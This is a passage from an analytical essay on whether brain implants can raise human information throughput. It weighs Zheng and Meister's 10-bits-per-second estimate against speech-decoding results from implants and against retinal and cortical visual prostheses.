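The senses can supply far more than this. In daylight people see with cones, retinal cells whose voltage varies with the light over a range of about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise. The maximum information rate of such a signal is its bandwidth multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power is proportional to the square of voltage, so the ratio is 100², and its logarithm is about 13.3. A cone's bandwidth is about 20 cycles per second, so it could carry roughly 270 bits per second, and the six million cones of one eye could carry about 1.6 billion. Zheng and Meister round this to a billion and divide it by the 10 bits per second of human behavior to get a hundred million, which they call the sifting number.

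That ratio compares the maximum rate of the cones with the rate people actually achieve. The cones would reach 1.6 billion bits per second only if bright light flickered over each one separately, as fast as that cone could respond. The retina also compresses the signal before sending it to the brain. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's rate at 100 million bits per second or less, and Xie and Alanwar cite guinea pig recordings that suggest about 10 million when scaled up to a human eye. *Vision* (2025) similarly gives about a megabyte per second leaving the retina, of which an observer can recognise about 40 bits. With these lower figures, the ratio is closer to a million.

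A factor of a million is still enormous, but where the narrowing happens matters more to the enhancement claim than the exact figure. Most of it happens between the retina and the decision, before the fingers or tongue are involved.

Zheng and Meister describe two modes of brain function. The "outer brain" handles sensory signals and muscle commands quickly and in parallel. The "inner brain" combines the few bits that matter at the moment with goals and memories, and decides what to do next. Angle accepts the distinction as a way of thinking about data but warns that no clean anatomical boundary separates the two. Engineers therefore have no single "inner brain" region to connect an implant to.

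Nobody knows why the inner brain is so slow, but it doesn't seem to be for lack of neurons. A single cortical neuron that spikes only a few times a second can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person's behaviour. A simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons can reproduce many features of the simple perceptual decisions that monkeys make in experiments. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, used 650,000 artificial neurons to sort photographs into a thousand categories, extracting 10 bits from an image of 1.2 million bits. The prefrontal cortex, heavily involved in planning and decisions, has about a billion neurons. Zheng and Meister suspect that it needs them to keep switching between small tasks, as a driver does when glancing from the road to the mirror to the speedometer. They call for experiments to find out.

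### One thing at a time

Ten bits per second would matter much less if people could run many trains of thought at once. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, Meister imagines a thousand parallel thoughts, each at ten bits per second, for a total of 10,000 bits per second. A person could voice only one of them at a time, but an implant might read them all out at once, which would justify Musk's complaint about bandwidth. The objection therefore depends largely on whether central processing is serial, handling one thing at a time.

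The laboratory evidence comes mostly from giving people two tasks at once. Suppose someone has to press a key with the left hand on hearing a tone and another with the right hand on seeing a light. If the light comes on very soon after the tone, the second response is late, even though the right hand is free. This delay, called the psychological refractory period, suggests that some stage between seeing and moving handles one decision at a time. Perception has a similar gap, called the attentional blink, in which people who have just spotted one item in a rapid series often miss another that follows shortly after it. *Artificial Stupidity* lists both as basic human bottlenecks.

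Everyday life fits the same pattern. At a party, a guest's ears process many sound frequencies in parallel, but the guest can follow only one conversation at a time. Chess players would gain a huge advantage from weighing several lines of play at once, but even grandmasters consider them one by one.

The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because much of it comes from players thinking aloud. Speech is serial, so this method could miss parallel work that players don't notice, such as whatever brings a few promising moves to a grandmaster's mind before the deliberate comparison begins. The evidence for the refractory period doesn't have this weakness, since it comes from reaction times, not self-reports. But it concerns simple, rapid responses, so it doesn't by itself show that an hour of reflection is serial too.

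Zheng and Meister offer an evolutionary explanation. The first nervous systems steered small animals towards food and away from predators. An animal can take only one path at a time, so it had no use for a brain that pursued several at once, and human thought inherited this restriction. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, and without that nobody can say whether an implant could get around the limit. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that the reason for the limit is unknown and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" it.

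### Why a telephone would do

Many people share Musk's sense that their inner life is much richer than anything they can put into words. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". At ten bits per second, a person has about a thousand (2¹⁰) possible thoughts or actions available in the next second. Because any one of them could happen, it feels as though all of them are happening. They compare this with eyesight, where a whole page seems sharp because the eyes can move to any part of it, but a reader whose gaze stays fixed on one letter can make out only a few letters on either side.

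They therefore predict that Musk's brain will communicate with the computer through Neuralink at about 10 bits per second, so he could just use a telephone, whose data rate engineers designed to match human speech. Jiang takes the remark as half a joke, but Meister repeated it to Scientific American.

Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps:

1. In every task that anyone has measured, people's choices carry somewhere between 5 and 50 bits per second.
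2. The muscles are not the cause, because taking information in is about as slow as acting on it.
3. The limit must therefore lie in the central, serial part of the brain.
4. An implant bypasses the muscles and leaves that part as it was, so it will not raise the rate.

Most published objections concern the first step, and say that Zheng and Meister have left out most of what a brain does.

### Balance, posture and basketball

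Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski then published a reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, the reply argues that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput.

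This is a good objection to the phrase "human behaviour of every kind", but it does little to support the enhancement claim. Someone who wants to keep pace with an AI needs to convey questions, judgements and decisions, and detailed signals about ankle corrections contain none of those. An implant that read these signals could help a paralysed person to walk or to control a robotic body, which is a different benefit. Sauerbrei also accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, and told the newspaper that the argument about those tasks was "pretty airtight". Xie and Alanwar likewise use the ten-bit figure only for language, reading and deliberate choice.

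Angle's estimate that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second looks like a counterexample, but it is too high because it treats every joint position as equally likely at every moment. The calculation gives each of 14 major joint groups ten possible positions and records them ten times a second, for a total of 14 × log₂10 × 10. In practice, a joint's current position limits where it can be a tenth of a second later. If each joint can only stay where it is or move one position either way, and it stays put nine times out of ten, the same description takes about 80 bits per second. Even these 80 bits are not all choices, since a person decides to walk across a room but leaves the knee movements to training and reflex.

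Angle takes the 465 as evidence that the body could express far more than the mind has been shown to select, not as a refutation. He concludes that if Zheng and Meister are right, thinking is a better candidate for replacement than the body. This challenges the idea that a slow body holds back a fast mind, which is striking because Angle makes implants.

Angle's main disagreement is about experience. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and the right hoop if it shows a dog. Each choice carries one bit. But the player also takes in a scene, shifts attention, feels the ball and adjusts the throw, and Angle estimates that this inner experience carries much more than 10 bits per second. He concludes that a channel that only sent commands would be a poor substitute for a body, even if it sent every choice correctly. This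 is a strong argument for giving patients high-resolution implants, including those meant to restore sight, but it doesn't suggest that the player could make more decisions per second.

Angle also jokes that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy on a choice between two options. The choice, "to be or not to be", contains one bit of information, while the speech runs to more than 250 words and contains over 1,200 bits by the calculation used for the typist. The amount of information in a piece of behaviour therefore depends on which task the observer is measuring, and a decision can take far more thought than the number of bits in its outcome suggests.

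### Would the mind be faster without the body?

This last point bears on the third step and does concern deliberate thought. Consider a chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then makes one of thirty legal moves. The move carries about 5 bits, so the player's behavioural information rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second. That rate does not measure how fast the player was thinking. Zheng and Meister measured what people take in and what they do with it, and neither measurement directly shows what passes through the mind in between.

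They still have a strong case that the muscles don't limit the rate. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister says that the rates for perception, movement and language all match, so the fingers and the larynx cannot be a tight bottleneck. The cube and card results support this, because they rule out the possibility that people take in and retain hundreds of bits per second but are slowed by their hands. The results are still consistent with a mind that takes in ten bits per second, processes them at a much higher rate, and expresses its conclusions at ten bits per second.

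Jiang leaves open the speed of such a hidden stream because all the measurements come from people acting through natural bodies on fixed tasks. Zheng and Meister come closest to estimating it with the game of Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the thinker must have chosen from about a million things, which is 20 bits. The choice takes a few seconds, so the rate is again about 10 bits per second or less, even with nothing to perceive or move. But this measures only the choice of a single item, not whatever the thinker considered and dropped.

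Jiang nevertheless does not expect the brain to contain a hidden, much faster stream of intentions, and argues from evolution. Mammalian brains have grown several thousandfold in volume, yet their rhythms have hardly changed. Some of the waves of activity that accompany rest, sleep and memory have similar frequencies in small and large brains. This is surprising, since signals in a larger brain have further to travel. György Buzsáki and colleagues proposed in 2013 that a small number of thick, fast-conducting fibres make up for the distance. Buzsáki later suggested that evolution preserved the brain's timing because of muscles. The proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so their muscles work on a similar timescale, and commands from different parts of the brain have to reach them within similar windows of time. On this view, the body helps to set the timing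 of the brain. The brain has never had to work with anything faster than muscles, so a stream of intentions running thousands of times faster would have had no use.

Jiang's argument makes a fast hidden stream less likely but doesn't rule it out. A clock limits how quickly one step follows another, but not how many things can happen at each step. The retina evolved in the same slow body, yet it sends millions of bits per second because a million fibres work in parallel. The argument limits thought only if thought is also serial, so it depends on the evidence from the refractory period and the party guest.

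If deliberate thought is serial, even its unspoken steps may be slow. Suppose the chess player imagines two moves every second, each one of thirty possibilities. These imagined moves amount to about 10 bits per second, and the player could say them aloud almost as fast as they came to mind. An implant that transmitted them would convey more than the final move alone, but little more than a microphone would pick up if the player thought aloud.

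Zheng and Meister themselves point to a weakness in the neural evidence. Researchers who record from the prefrontal cortex often find that a few patterns account for most of the activity, which seems to fit a slow and simple inner brain. But the animals in these experiments usually perform very simple tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between the same two stimuli, and their brain activity can't be much more varied than the task. Zheng and Meister speculate that the prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, each for its own minor task, and that people switch rapidly between these tasks. If many modules did deliberate work at the same time, the case for the telephone would be much weaker.

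Implants may settle the matter. Neuralink's best Webgrid score, 11.32 bits per second, already equals what Paul Fitts measured for arm movements in the 1950s. It is about twice the 5 to 6 bits per second that mouse users reached in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, though that study scored pointing differently. Scores of 20 or 30 would be only weak evidence against Zheng and Meister, because the rates in their own table vary widely. A better test is how fast someone can compose new sentences through an implant, because then the content has to come from the person. At the 5 bits per word used for typists, the trial participant who reached 75 words per minute was sending about 6 bits per second, less than half the rate of a narrator. Musk's first milestone of 100 bits per second would mean 1,200 words a minute, and his second, 1,000 bits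 per second, would mean 12,000. An average typist can already send three times as much by talking.

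## Reading thoughts from neural activity

Speech carries about 13 bits per second. Premise 2 requires an implant that reads out far more than that, so it must pick up more than the words a person is trying to say. The fastest communication implants pick up only those words. They have improved a great deal since 2023, but the reasons they work so well also make them hard to extend to thoughts in general.

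### From attempted speech to text

Casey Harrell, a man in his forties with ALS, can no longer speak intelligibly. In 2023 surgeons placed four Utah arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, in his speech motor cortex, which controls the muscles of the face, mouth and throat. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe how a system from the University of California, Davis (UC Davis) turns his attempts to talk into text:

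1. The system samples the voltage at each electrode 30,000 times a second. For every 20 milliseconds it keeps two numbers per electrode, one for how often the voltage crossed a threshold that suggests a spike, and one for the strength of the signal at the frequencies where spikes show up. That makes 512 numbers.
2. To train the decoder, researchers show Harrell a sentence and he tries to say it. Software converts the sentence into phonemes, the units of sound such as the "p" in "pat", of which American English has 39. The researchers know which phonemes he attempted and in what order, but not exactly when. The training method therefore adds up the probabilities of all the possible timings and adjusts a neural network to raise the total.
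3. Every 80 milliseconds the trained network estimates how likely it is that he is attempting each phoneme, or none.
4. A language model, which is software that estimates how likely one word is to follow others, finds the most probable sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.
5. The words appear on a screen one by one. At the end of the sentence, a synthetic version of Harrell's old voice can read them aloud.

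The fourth step has a large effect on the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives "b" a 60% chance and "p" a 40% chance at the start of the last word in "I ate a _ear". The neural evidence alone favours "bear". But if "pear" is 50 times as likely as "bear" after "I ate a", the combined odds are about 33 to 1 in favour of "pear". *A Lost Voice Regained* reports that an earlier version of the UC Davis system listed the 100 most likely sentences and then ranked them with the help of a large language model.

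Khanday (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, decoded speech without a language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong. If those errors fell at random, only about a quarter of five-letter words would be correct. The language model's vocabulary also affects accuracy. In a 2023 Stanford study, the decoder got about a fifth of phonemes wrong before any correction. With a language model limited to 50 words, it got 9.1% of words wrong, compared with 23.8% for a 125,000-word vocabulary, according to *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026).

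However, a language model is biased towards what people usually say, so decoding mistakes tend to come out as fairly fluent English. One sentence decoded from Harrell's brain activity, which he rated as mostly correct, read "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The model helps least when someone says something unexpected, which a person trying to contribute to a superintelligence's work would presumably want to do quite often.

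Like the N1 when it steers a cursor, speech implants pick up attempted movements, not ideas. A co-director of the laboratory says in Nadine Yehya's report for UC Davis that the team records from the part of the brain "that's trying to send these commands to the muscles". Matthew Willsey implanted Paradromics' Connexus in its first trial participant, a 68-year-old woman from Michigan. He explains in News India Times' *She lost her voice* that when she tries to say a "p", the signal doesn't reach her mouth, but the device picks it up. Stanford researchers decoded the pen strokes of attempted handwriting in 2021, which showed, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), that any expressive sequence of movements will work if a decoder can read it reliably.

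### Speeds and error rates

In 2017 the record for typing with an implant was 8 words per minute, according to MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It*. By 2023 a woman with ALS had reached 62 words per minute by attempting to speak, according to Stanford's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*. A severely paralysed woman in a study at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reached 78 words per minute the same year, with a smaller vocabulary.

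| Year | Team | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Words wrong | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Stanford | 62 | 125,000 | 23.8% | Prompted sentences |
| 2023 | UCSF | 78 | 1,024 | 25.5% | Prompted sentences, silent |
| 2026 | UC Davis | 31 | 125,000 | under 1% | Prompted sentences, aloud |
| 2026 | UC Davis | 50 | 125,000 | 3.5% | Prompted sentences, silent |
| 2026 | UC Davis | 56 | 125,000 | no figure | Everyday use |
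| 2026 | Neuralink | 75 | 125,000 | 5.8% | Not stated |

The table omits the highest speed in this literature because it is misleading. A system that produces speech about a second after it detects an attempt to speak reached 91 words per minute when the user chose from 50 set phrases, but only 47.5 with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Choosing one of 50 equally likely phrases conveys 5.6 bits. If the phrases average five words, 91 words per minute is 18 phrases per minute, or 1.7 bits per second. At the typist's 5 bits per word, 47.5 words per minute is about 4 bits per second, so the user conveyed less than half as much information per second at the higher speed.

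Harrell's everyday use is the most impressive result in the table. Over 19 months, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without a researcher present, and he kept a full-time job. He produced 183,060 sentences and rated 92% of them at least mostly correct, counting those he had corrected himself. With a head-controlled mouse, he had managed 6.3 words per minute. The decoder also needed little training. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, which covers his first months with the implant, reports 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after half an hour of prompted speech, and 90.2% with 125,000 words after another 1.4 hours.

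He first tried to vocalise the words, at about 30 words per minute. Mouthing them silently took less effort and raised his speed to more than 50 words per minute, but the decoder made more mistakes.

Text slows a conversation down even when the decoder is accurate. Estado de Minas' *Implantes cerebrais abrem uma nova possibilidade para pacientes com ELA* (2026) describes older systems, in which the computer spoke only after the user had watched the words appear and clicked to finish the sentence. For the Society for Neuroscience conference in November 2026, UC Davis researchers prepared results from a system that turns neural signals directly into sound, with a delay of 10 milliseconds. Johnson's *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* reports that a reanalysis raised the intelligibility of a 46-year-old man's words to 94%, and that a 58-year-old woman who had trained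 as a singer sang a scale. Outside experts still want to see tests in real time. Cindy Chestek, a biomedical engineer at the University of Michigan who was not involved, called the system the first that is good enough for real communication. The gains in timing, tone and clarity let people interrupt, hesitate and joke, but they don't make anyone talk faster than other people do.

Neuralink announced its figure of 75 words per minute on 28 October 2026. It comes from one participant with ALS in the first week of use, and is a striking result for that stage. The speed is equivalent to about 6 bits per second, before deducting for the one word in 17 that was wrong. 江流川 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, points out that Neuralink has not said whether 75 was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was reading out sentences supplied by the company. If the sentences were supplied, the participant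 chose none of the content, and the figure measures only how fast the implant can relay it.

### Why ideas are harder to read

Speech suits an implant unusually well. Its motor commands are concentrated in a few small patches of cortex, and engineers can learn what those commands look like by asking someone to say a sentence shown on a screen. Researchers can't prompt ideas in the same way, because nobody can have a half-formed doubt about a business plan fifty times on cue while a computer records when each one occurs. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about language. When people listen or read, the experimenter knows the content and timing of the words, but when people generate words internally, researchers have to make sure that they are decoding the words and not the cue that prompted them.

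The N1 also records from only a tiny fraction of the brain's neurons. If each of its 1,024 electrodes picks up three neurons, it samples about 3,000 out of 86 billion, or one in 28 million. That is enough to steer a cursor, because many motor neurons take part in every movement. But it may miss nearly all of the activity behind a memory or plan when that activity is spread over many regions.

John Krakauer, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins University, raised this problem in 2020 after Neuralink's demonstration with pigs. He told Inverse that the device sat over a single sensorimotor area. Anyone who wanted to read thoughts instead of movements would have to decide where to put the devices and how many to use, assuming they knew the neural basis of thoughts. Neuralink had not addressed either question.

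Electrode location matters even for speech. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from four people while they spoke, imagined speaking, listened and read. An array in a region called 55b picked up both imagined speech and listening in one man, but an array in the same region in another man was too uninformative to keep in the analysis. Engineers can adapt to these differences by training a separate decoder for each person, but they need to know what each person was trying to say, which brings back the problem of the missing prompt.

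The signals also change from day to day. Khanday traced most of the variation in decoding accuracy to signals that degraded between sessions. The UC Davis team deals with drift by retraining the decoder in the background while Harrell talks. Card and colleagues compared the patterns of activity on different days with a measure that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. On three of the four arrays, it stayed above 0.6 for days more than 18 months apart, so the patterns changed but remained recognisable. A decoder for a simple enough task can work without retraining. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a participant with ALS used six spoken commands for three months with a median accuracy of about 91% and no recalibration. A vocabulary of ideas would leave much less room than six commands for the signal to drift before the decoder confused one item with another.

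Some changes are mechanical. An electrode picks out neurons only within about a hair's width, so a thread that shifts that far ends up next to different cells. When threads pulled back from Noland Arbaugh's brain, engineers improved the software and restored his cursor score using fewer electrodes. This worked because one neuron with a preferred direction can replace another. If a signal depended on particular cells, losing them might mean losing the signal permanently. Scar tissue can also build up around electrodes, and Popular Science's *Brain interfaces aren’t nearly as easy as Elon Musk makes them seem* quotes a scientist who likens the effect to listening through a thicker wall. But neither problem is inevitable. More than 90% of the electrodes on each of Harrell's arrays could still detect spikes after 19 months.

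Adding electrodes helps with all of this, but slowly if Nicolelis's group is right that information rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons. By that rule, going from 1,000 to 3,000 electrodes, as Neuralink plans, would add about 16% more information. Electrodes in new regions could do better, but researchers would first have to learn what the activity there means.

### Inner speech

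People do much of their thinking in words. An implant that could pick up this inner speech would not have to wait for them to speak, or even to try. Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech appears in the motor cortex as a weaker version of attempted speech. Words that produced similar patterns when participants tried to say them also did so when participants only imagined saying them, but the differences between words were smaller. For one woman, a decoder could identify which of seven words she was trying to say 98% of the time, and which she was imagining saying up to 73% of the time. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

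Three participants then imagined saying sentences shown on a screen while a decoder identified the words in real time. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong. Two of the three also tried a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates between 26% and 54%. All three preferred imagining speech to attempting it, because it was less tiring. Kunz and colleagues think imagined speech could eventually bring users up to the speed of normal speech, since it avoids the breath control that slows paralysed people down, but they do not suggest that it would be faster than that.

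The researchers also looked for thoughts they had not told participants to have. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. The decoder could read the sequence from her speech cortex while she held it in mind, probably because she was silently repeating something like "up, right, up". When she memorised a drawing made of three lines, which also called for a sequence of movements, the decoder did no better than chance. The implant seems to have picked up the words she used to remember the arrows but nothing of the picture, so it would miss most of the thinking of an engineer who thinks in diagrams.

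When participants thought about something, such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues report that they could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. They write that better recording might make this possible, but that some people's inner monologue may never form definite sentences.

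### Meaning from brain scans

A different approach tries to recover what someone means without the exact words. In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues in Texas used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, to reconstruct the gist of stories that people were hearing or imagining. The scanner covers the whole brain, which avoids Krakauer's question of where to put the device. But blood oxygen takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after neurons become active, and in that time an ordinary speaker says more than 25 words. The decoder has to use a language model to guess most of them. It also needed many hours of training on each person, and that person's cooperation.

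Yang and colleagues warn against treating a reconstruction of this kind like a transcript, because the two need different tests. "Don't sell the shares before Tuesday" and "wait before selling the shares" have much the same gist, but only the first includes the day. Several of these researchers work for a company called Uploading, so they are unlikely to oppose the larger ambition. Even so, they place decoding meaning and a two-way exchange of thoughts among the later stages of a path that begins with commands and language.

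### Whether the user meant it

Jiang argues that even if all these technical problems were solved and an implant could identify every word that became active in the brain, this would not amount to communication. A word may become active as a candidate that the speaker then rejects. A person may prepare an action and then cancel it, or have a feeling that a classifier can detect before they are willing to express it. Someone who thinks of an insult but says something polite has expressed only the polite version. A decoded state becomes a statement when the person recognises it, selects it and accepts it as theirs, which takes time.

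After each sentence, Harrell could correct the text with his eyes or a cursor, and then he rated it. He corrected 23,566 sentences, changing about one word in eight. With a faster decoder, checking would take up a larger share of the time. If an implant drafted 1,000 words per minute from someone's inner speech, and that person read everything before releasing it at the usual reading speed of 238 words per minute, the output would be 238 words per minute, or less if any of the text needed changing.

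People don't check every word before they speak. In ordinary speech, and with implants that decode attempted speech, trying to say a word serves as confirmation that the person wants to say it. Kunz and colleagues found a component of neural activity that separates attempted from imagined words, and they trained a decoder to ignore the imagined ones. They also tested a mental password that one participant could think of to turn on inner-speech decoding. The system correctly identified whether the password was present 98.75% of the time. The password protects privacy, but once decoding is on, it doesn't separate considered remarks from passing ones.

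Jiang's objection is therefore weak against today's speech implants but much stronger against the implants that premise 2 needs. As decoding moves from words that people try to say to words that merely occur to them, it loses the signal that shows which words they mean to express. Jiang accepts that good prediction can reduce the number of explicit choices, as autocomplete does. But a user who accepts predictions without checking them is no longer the sole author of the text.

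### What other critics objected to

Other well-known criticisms of Musk's plans are less about decoding than they appear. Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, complained in a November 2025 Guardian article that rich people with "dumb transhumanist ideas" confuse the public about neurotechnology. He called Neuralink's own work legitimate but objected to Musk's talk of telepathy. The part of the article reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society gives no technical reason why telepathy would fail. Maruccia's *Transhumanism "bullshit" is hindering legit neurotech research, experts warn* quotes Hendricks's line "Biology doesn't work like a computer" as a reply to the idea of uploading memories into a robotic body. In Digital Trends' *Here’s what a neuroscientist really thinks about Elon Musk’s Neuralink*, Krakauer similarly complained about overselling, though he was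 excited about the engineering.

MIT Technology Review gave more specific reasons in 2017. Opening a healthy person's skull puts their life at risk, and methods for safely recording from more than a hundred neurons at once existed mostly as designs. The second reason is out of date, as Harrell's 256 electrodes show, but the magazine was right about the schedule. Musk had said that healthy people could be getting implants within eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027, and no announced trial has given a healthy person an N1. Facebook had promised 100 words per minute from a skullcap within two years. Nine years later, none of the speech implants described here has reached that speed, even with electrodes in the brain. The magazine also said that people might one day turn thoughts into text as fast as they talk, which now looks well within reach.

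In *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues, like Zheng and Meister, that people are limited to around talking speed whatever the medium. He concludes that telepathy with machines would be a rather useless product. His objection would hold even if decoding were perfect, but it is open to the same doubts as Zheng and Meister's estimate. Hoel's doubt that there is much more to read complements Krakauer's doubt that anyone would know where to read it.

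### Testing Musk's forecast

Musk forecast in October that output would far exceed the fastest speech or typing within a few years. Conversational English runs at roughly 160 words per minute, according to The Compute Optimist's *AI Is Helping People With Paralysis Reclaim Their Voices*, and the fastest talkers are much faster. A fair test would require at least twice the conversational rate, or 320 words per minute, which is about 27 bits per second by the method used for the typist. The participant would have to compose the sentences, use an unrestricted vocabulary and sustain the rate beyond a short burst. Few errors could remain after correction, and the time spent on corrections would count.

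No study has come near this. The best result with a large vocabulary, Neuralink's 75 words per minute, is under half the conversational rate, and the best in everyday use, Harrell's 56, is about a third of it. Neuralink's goal for the VOICE trial is 140 words per minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). That would be a wonderful result for patients, but it is still slower than ordinary talk. Tesla Mag notes that neither the company nor the blog post Musk was commenting on gives a data rate or a date to support his forecast.

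The trend since 2023 doesn't support it either. Large-vocabulary error rates have fallen from 23.8% to 5.8% at Neuralink and below 1% at UC Davis, but the top speed has barely changed from 78 words per minute three years ago. This may be partly because the decoder is no longer the slowest part of the system. Harrell sped up by changing how he tried to speak. An implant that reads commands meant for the mouth can deliver them only as fast as the brain issues them, which in a healthy brain is the speed of speech. Better decoders should therefore bring patients up to about 160 words per minute, but no further. To go much faster, an implant would have to read something else. The leading candidate, inner speech, has so far produced more errors and has not been shown to be faster.

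A future demonstration could also pass a words-per-minute test without showing what Musk predicts. One of Neuralink's October prototypes lets the participant think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, which an AI agent carries out on the computer. Such an agent could turn a ten-word request into a thousand-word letter in seconds, a rate of thousands of words per minute, but almost all of the content would have come from the AI. To measure the person's share, researchers could ask participants to describe something that neither the AI nor the listener can see or guess, such as the arrangement of furniture in an unfamiliar room. They could then count how many correct details the listener learns per minute with the implant and compare that with the count by telephone.

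## Putting knowledge and skills into the brain

Premise 3 requires implants to write to the brain as well as read from it. An implant might deliver a sensation, such as a flash of light, a fact the person had never read or heard, such as the boiling point of ethanol, or a skill, such as playing a Chopin study. These differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers have used implants to produce sensations in people since the 1960s, but nobody has reported using one to give a person a fact or a skill.

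### Spots of light

In a healthy eye, light-sensitive cells pass signals through the other layers of the retina to the optic nerve, which leads towards the visual cortex at the back of the head. A small electric current from an electrode can also activate neurons along this route, making the person see a spot of light, called a phosphene, although no light has entered the eye. The visual cortex contains a distorted map of the visual field, so current in a different place produces a spot in a different position. A computer connected to a camera can draw a crude picture by choosing which electrodes to switch on.

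*Modulating Brain Activity with Invasive Brain–Computer Interface* recounts that in 1968 Brindley and Lewin put electrodes in the right half of a blind patient's visual cortex, and she saw light in the left half of her visual field. More recently, a 57-year-old woman who had been blind for 16 years received 96 electrodes in her visual cortex. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* reports that 88 of them made her see spots of light (phosphenes), and that electrodes only 0.4 millimetres apart could produce separate spots. After training, she recognised letters such as I, L, C, V and O, and in one set of tests she located objects without error. Surgeons removed the electrodes after six months.

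Each neuron in the visual cortex responds to its own patch of the visual field, and the patches grow larger away from the centre of gaze, according to Discover Magazine's *Brain Implants Like Neuralink’s Blindsight Help Restore Sight, But Face Pixel Problems*. Adding electrodes to a visual implant therefore doesn't sharpen the picture as adding pixels would. It is also hard to predict what someone will see when several electrodes are on at once. *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* concludes that the evidence so far mainly supports using these implants to see simple shapes and letters and to find objects.

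Neuralink's Blindsight is meant to work this way. In early December 2026, Musk wrote that the first implant would come soon but gave no date and named no patient, according to Infobae's *Elon Musk confirma que “pronto” llegará el chip cerebral de Neuralink* (2026), which adds that the company had reported no human implant by November. He had previously promised one by the end of 2025, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. Neuralink's published results come from monkeys, one of which responded about two-thirds of the time to visual cues produced only by stimulation, according to The Debrief's *Neuralink Tests Show Monkey Can “See” Without Using Its Eyes*. Others are further ahead in human trials. Illinois Tech's *Third Successful Implantation of Wireless Visual Prosthesis Brain Implant* describes a wireless device that surgeons have placed in the visual cortex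 of three participants.

Musk compares Blindsight's first images to Atari graphics. He expects later versions to surpass natural sight and add infrared, ultraviolet and radar. A sighted person doesn't need surgery to see beyond the visible spectrum, since night-vision goggles already turn infrared into visible light.

### Retinal implants

The most widely used visual prosthesis, Argus II, has had more than 350 users. Its computer reduces each camera image to 60 pixels, one for each electrode on the retina, according to *Benefits of thermal and distance-filtered imaging for wayfinding with prosthetic vision*. *Feasibility of Intraocular Projection for Treatment of Intractable Corneal Opacity* reports that most patients with Argus II or a similar device, Alpha AMS, had vision below 20/1200. Someone with 20/1200 vision must stand 20 feet from a letter that a person with normal sight can read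 from 1,200 feet. The American threshold for legal blindness is 20/200. Zheng and Meister called the approach "altogether unsuccessful" because every patient remained legally blind and the main manufacturers had gone out of business.

That verdict is now too harsh. A newer implant, PRIMA, is for people who have lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration, which kills the retina's light-sensitive cells there but leaves other retinal cells alive. Glasses with a camera project near-infrared light onto a chip under the retina, and the chip turns the light into current. *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (2025) describes a trial in which 38 people received the chip. Of the 32 whom researchers could test a year later, 26 had gained at least ten letters on a standard eye chart. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious adverse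 events, most within two months of surgery, and nearly all of those early ones resolved.

The average gain was 25.5 letters, according to Science Corporation's *Science Corp. Announces European Commercial Launch of PRIMA*. Each line of the chart has five letters and is about a fifth smaller than the line above, so the average participant could read letters just under a third the size of those they could read before. The glasses can magnify, so this gain reflects both the chip and the zoom. Of the 32 participants, 27 could read letters and words, and some could read pages of a book, according to Physics World. PRIMA has been on sale in Europe since its approval there in July 2026, and its maker is seeking American approval, as Stan (2026) reports in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*.

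PRIMA works in large part because the chip replaces only dead cells at the start of the visual pathway, leaving the surviving retina and the cortex to interpret the signal much as they always have. Even so, patients needed months of training to make sense of what they saw. An implant that delivered knowledge would have to connect to the brain much further along, where engineers know far less about what the signals mean.

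### Seeing and being told

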